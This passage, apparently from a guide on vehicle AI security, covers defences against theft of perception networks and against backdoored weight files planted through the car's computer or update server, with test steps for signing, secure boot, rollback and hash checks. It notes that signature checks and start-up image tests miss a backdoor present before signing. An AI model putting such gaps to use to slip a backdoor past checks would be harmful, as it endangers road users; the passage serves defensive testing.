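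Common defences against model theft suit online services better than cars. *FlowGuard* (2026) points out that some methods need many queries from one identifiable client before they can detect theft, while others distort the returned probabilities and so do not stop an attacker who uses only the final labels. Distorting a detector's confidence could also make the vehicle less safe. It is simpler to restrict access to the raw outputs and to encrypt the stored weights so that an attacker can't just copy them from the car's computer.

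### Altered weights and updates

An attacker with access to the vehicle's computer or the update server can replace a tested network with a backdoored one. Ordinary IT security provides most of the protection against this. The manufacturer signs the weight file, the vehicle checks the signature before loading it, and secure boot ensures that nobody has replaced the software that does the check. Wallace Ruiz proposes reusing the security certificates that already exist for secure boot, cryptographic libraries and update mechanisms, and also treating model storage and loading as components that a laboratory can certify.

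These protections are easier to test than a backdoor, because the correct behaviour is clear:

- Change one weight in the file. The vehicle should refuse to load it.
- Install an older, correctly signed version with a known weakness. The vehicle should reject it.
- Interrupt an update. The vehicle should return to the last complete version.
- Change the weights in memory after loading. A periodic hash check should notice.

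The tester should also compare the hash of the network file in the vehicle with the hash recorded in the test report. Developers often convert a network to lower numerical precision for the vehicle's processor, so the installed file may differ from the tested one for legitimate reasons. In that case, the tester has to repeat the perception tests on the converted version.

Running a fixed set of images through the network at start-up and comparing the outputs with stored results can detect accidental damage to the weights, but not a carefully designed backdoor, because the images do not contain its trigger. Signature checks also miss a backdoor that was already present when the manufacturer signed the file, so every vehicle will accept the file.
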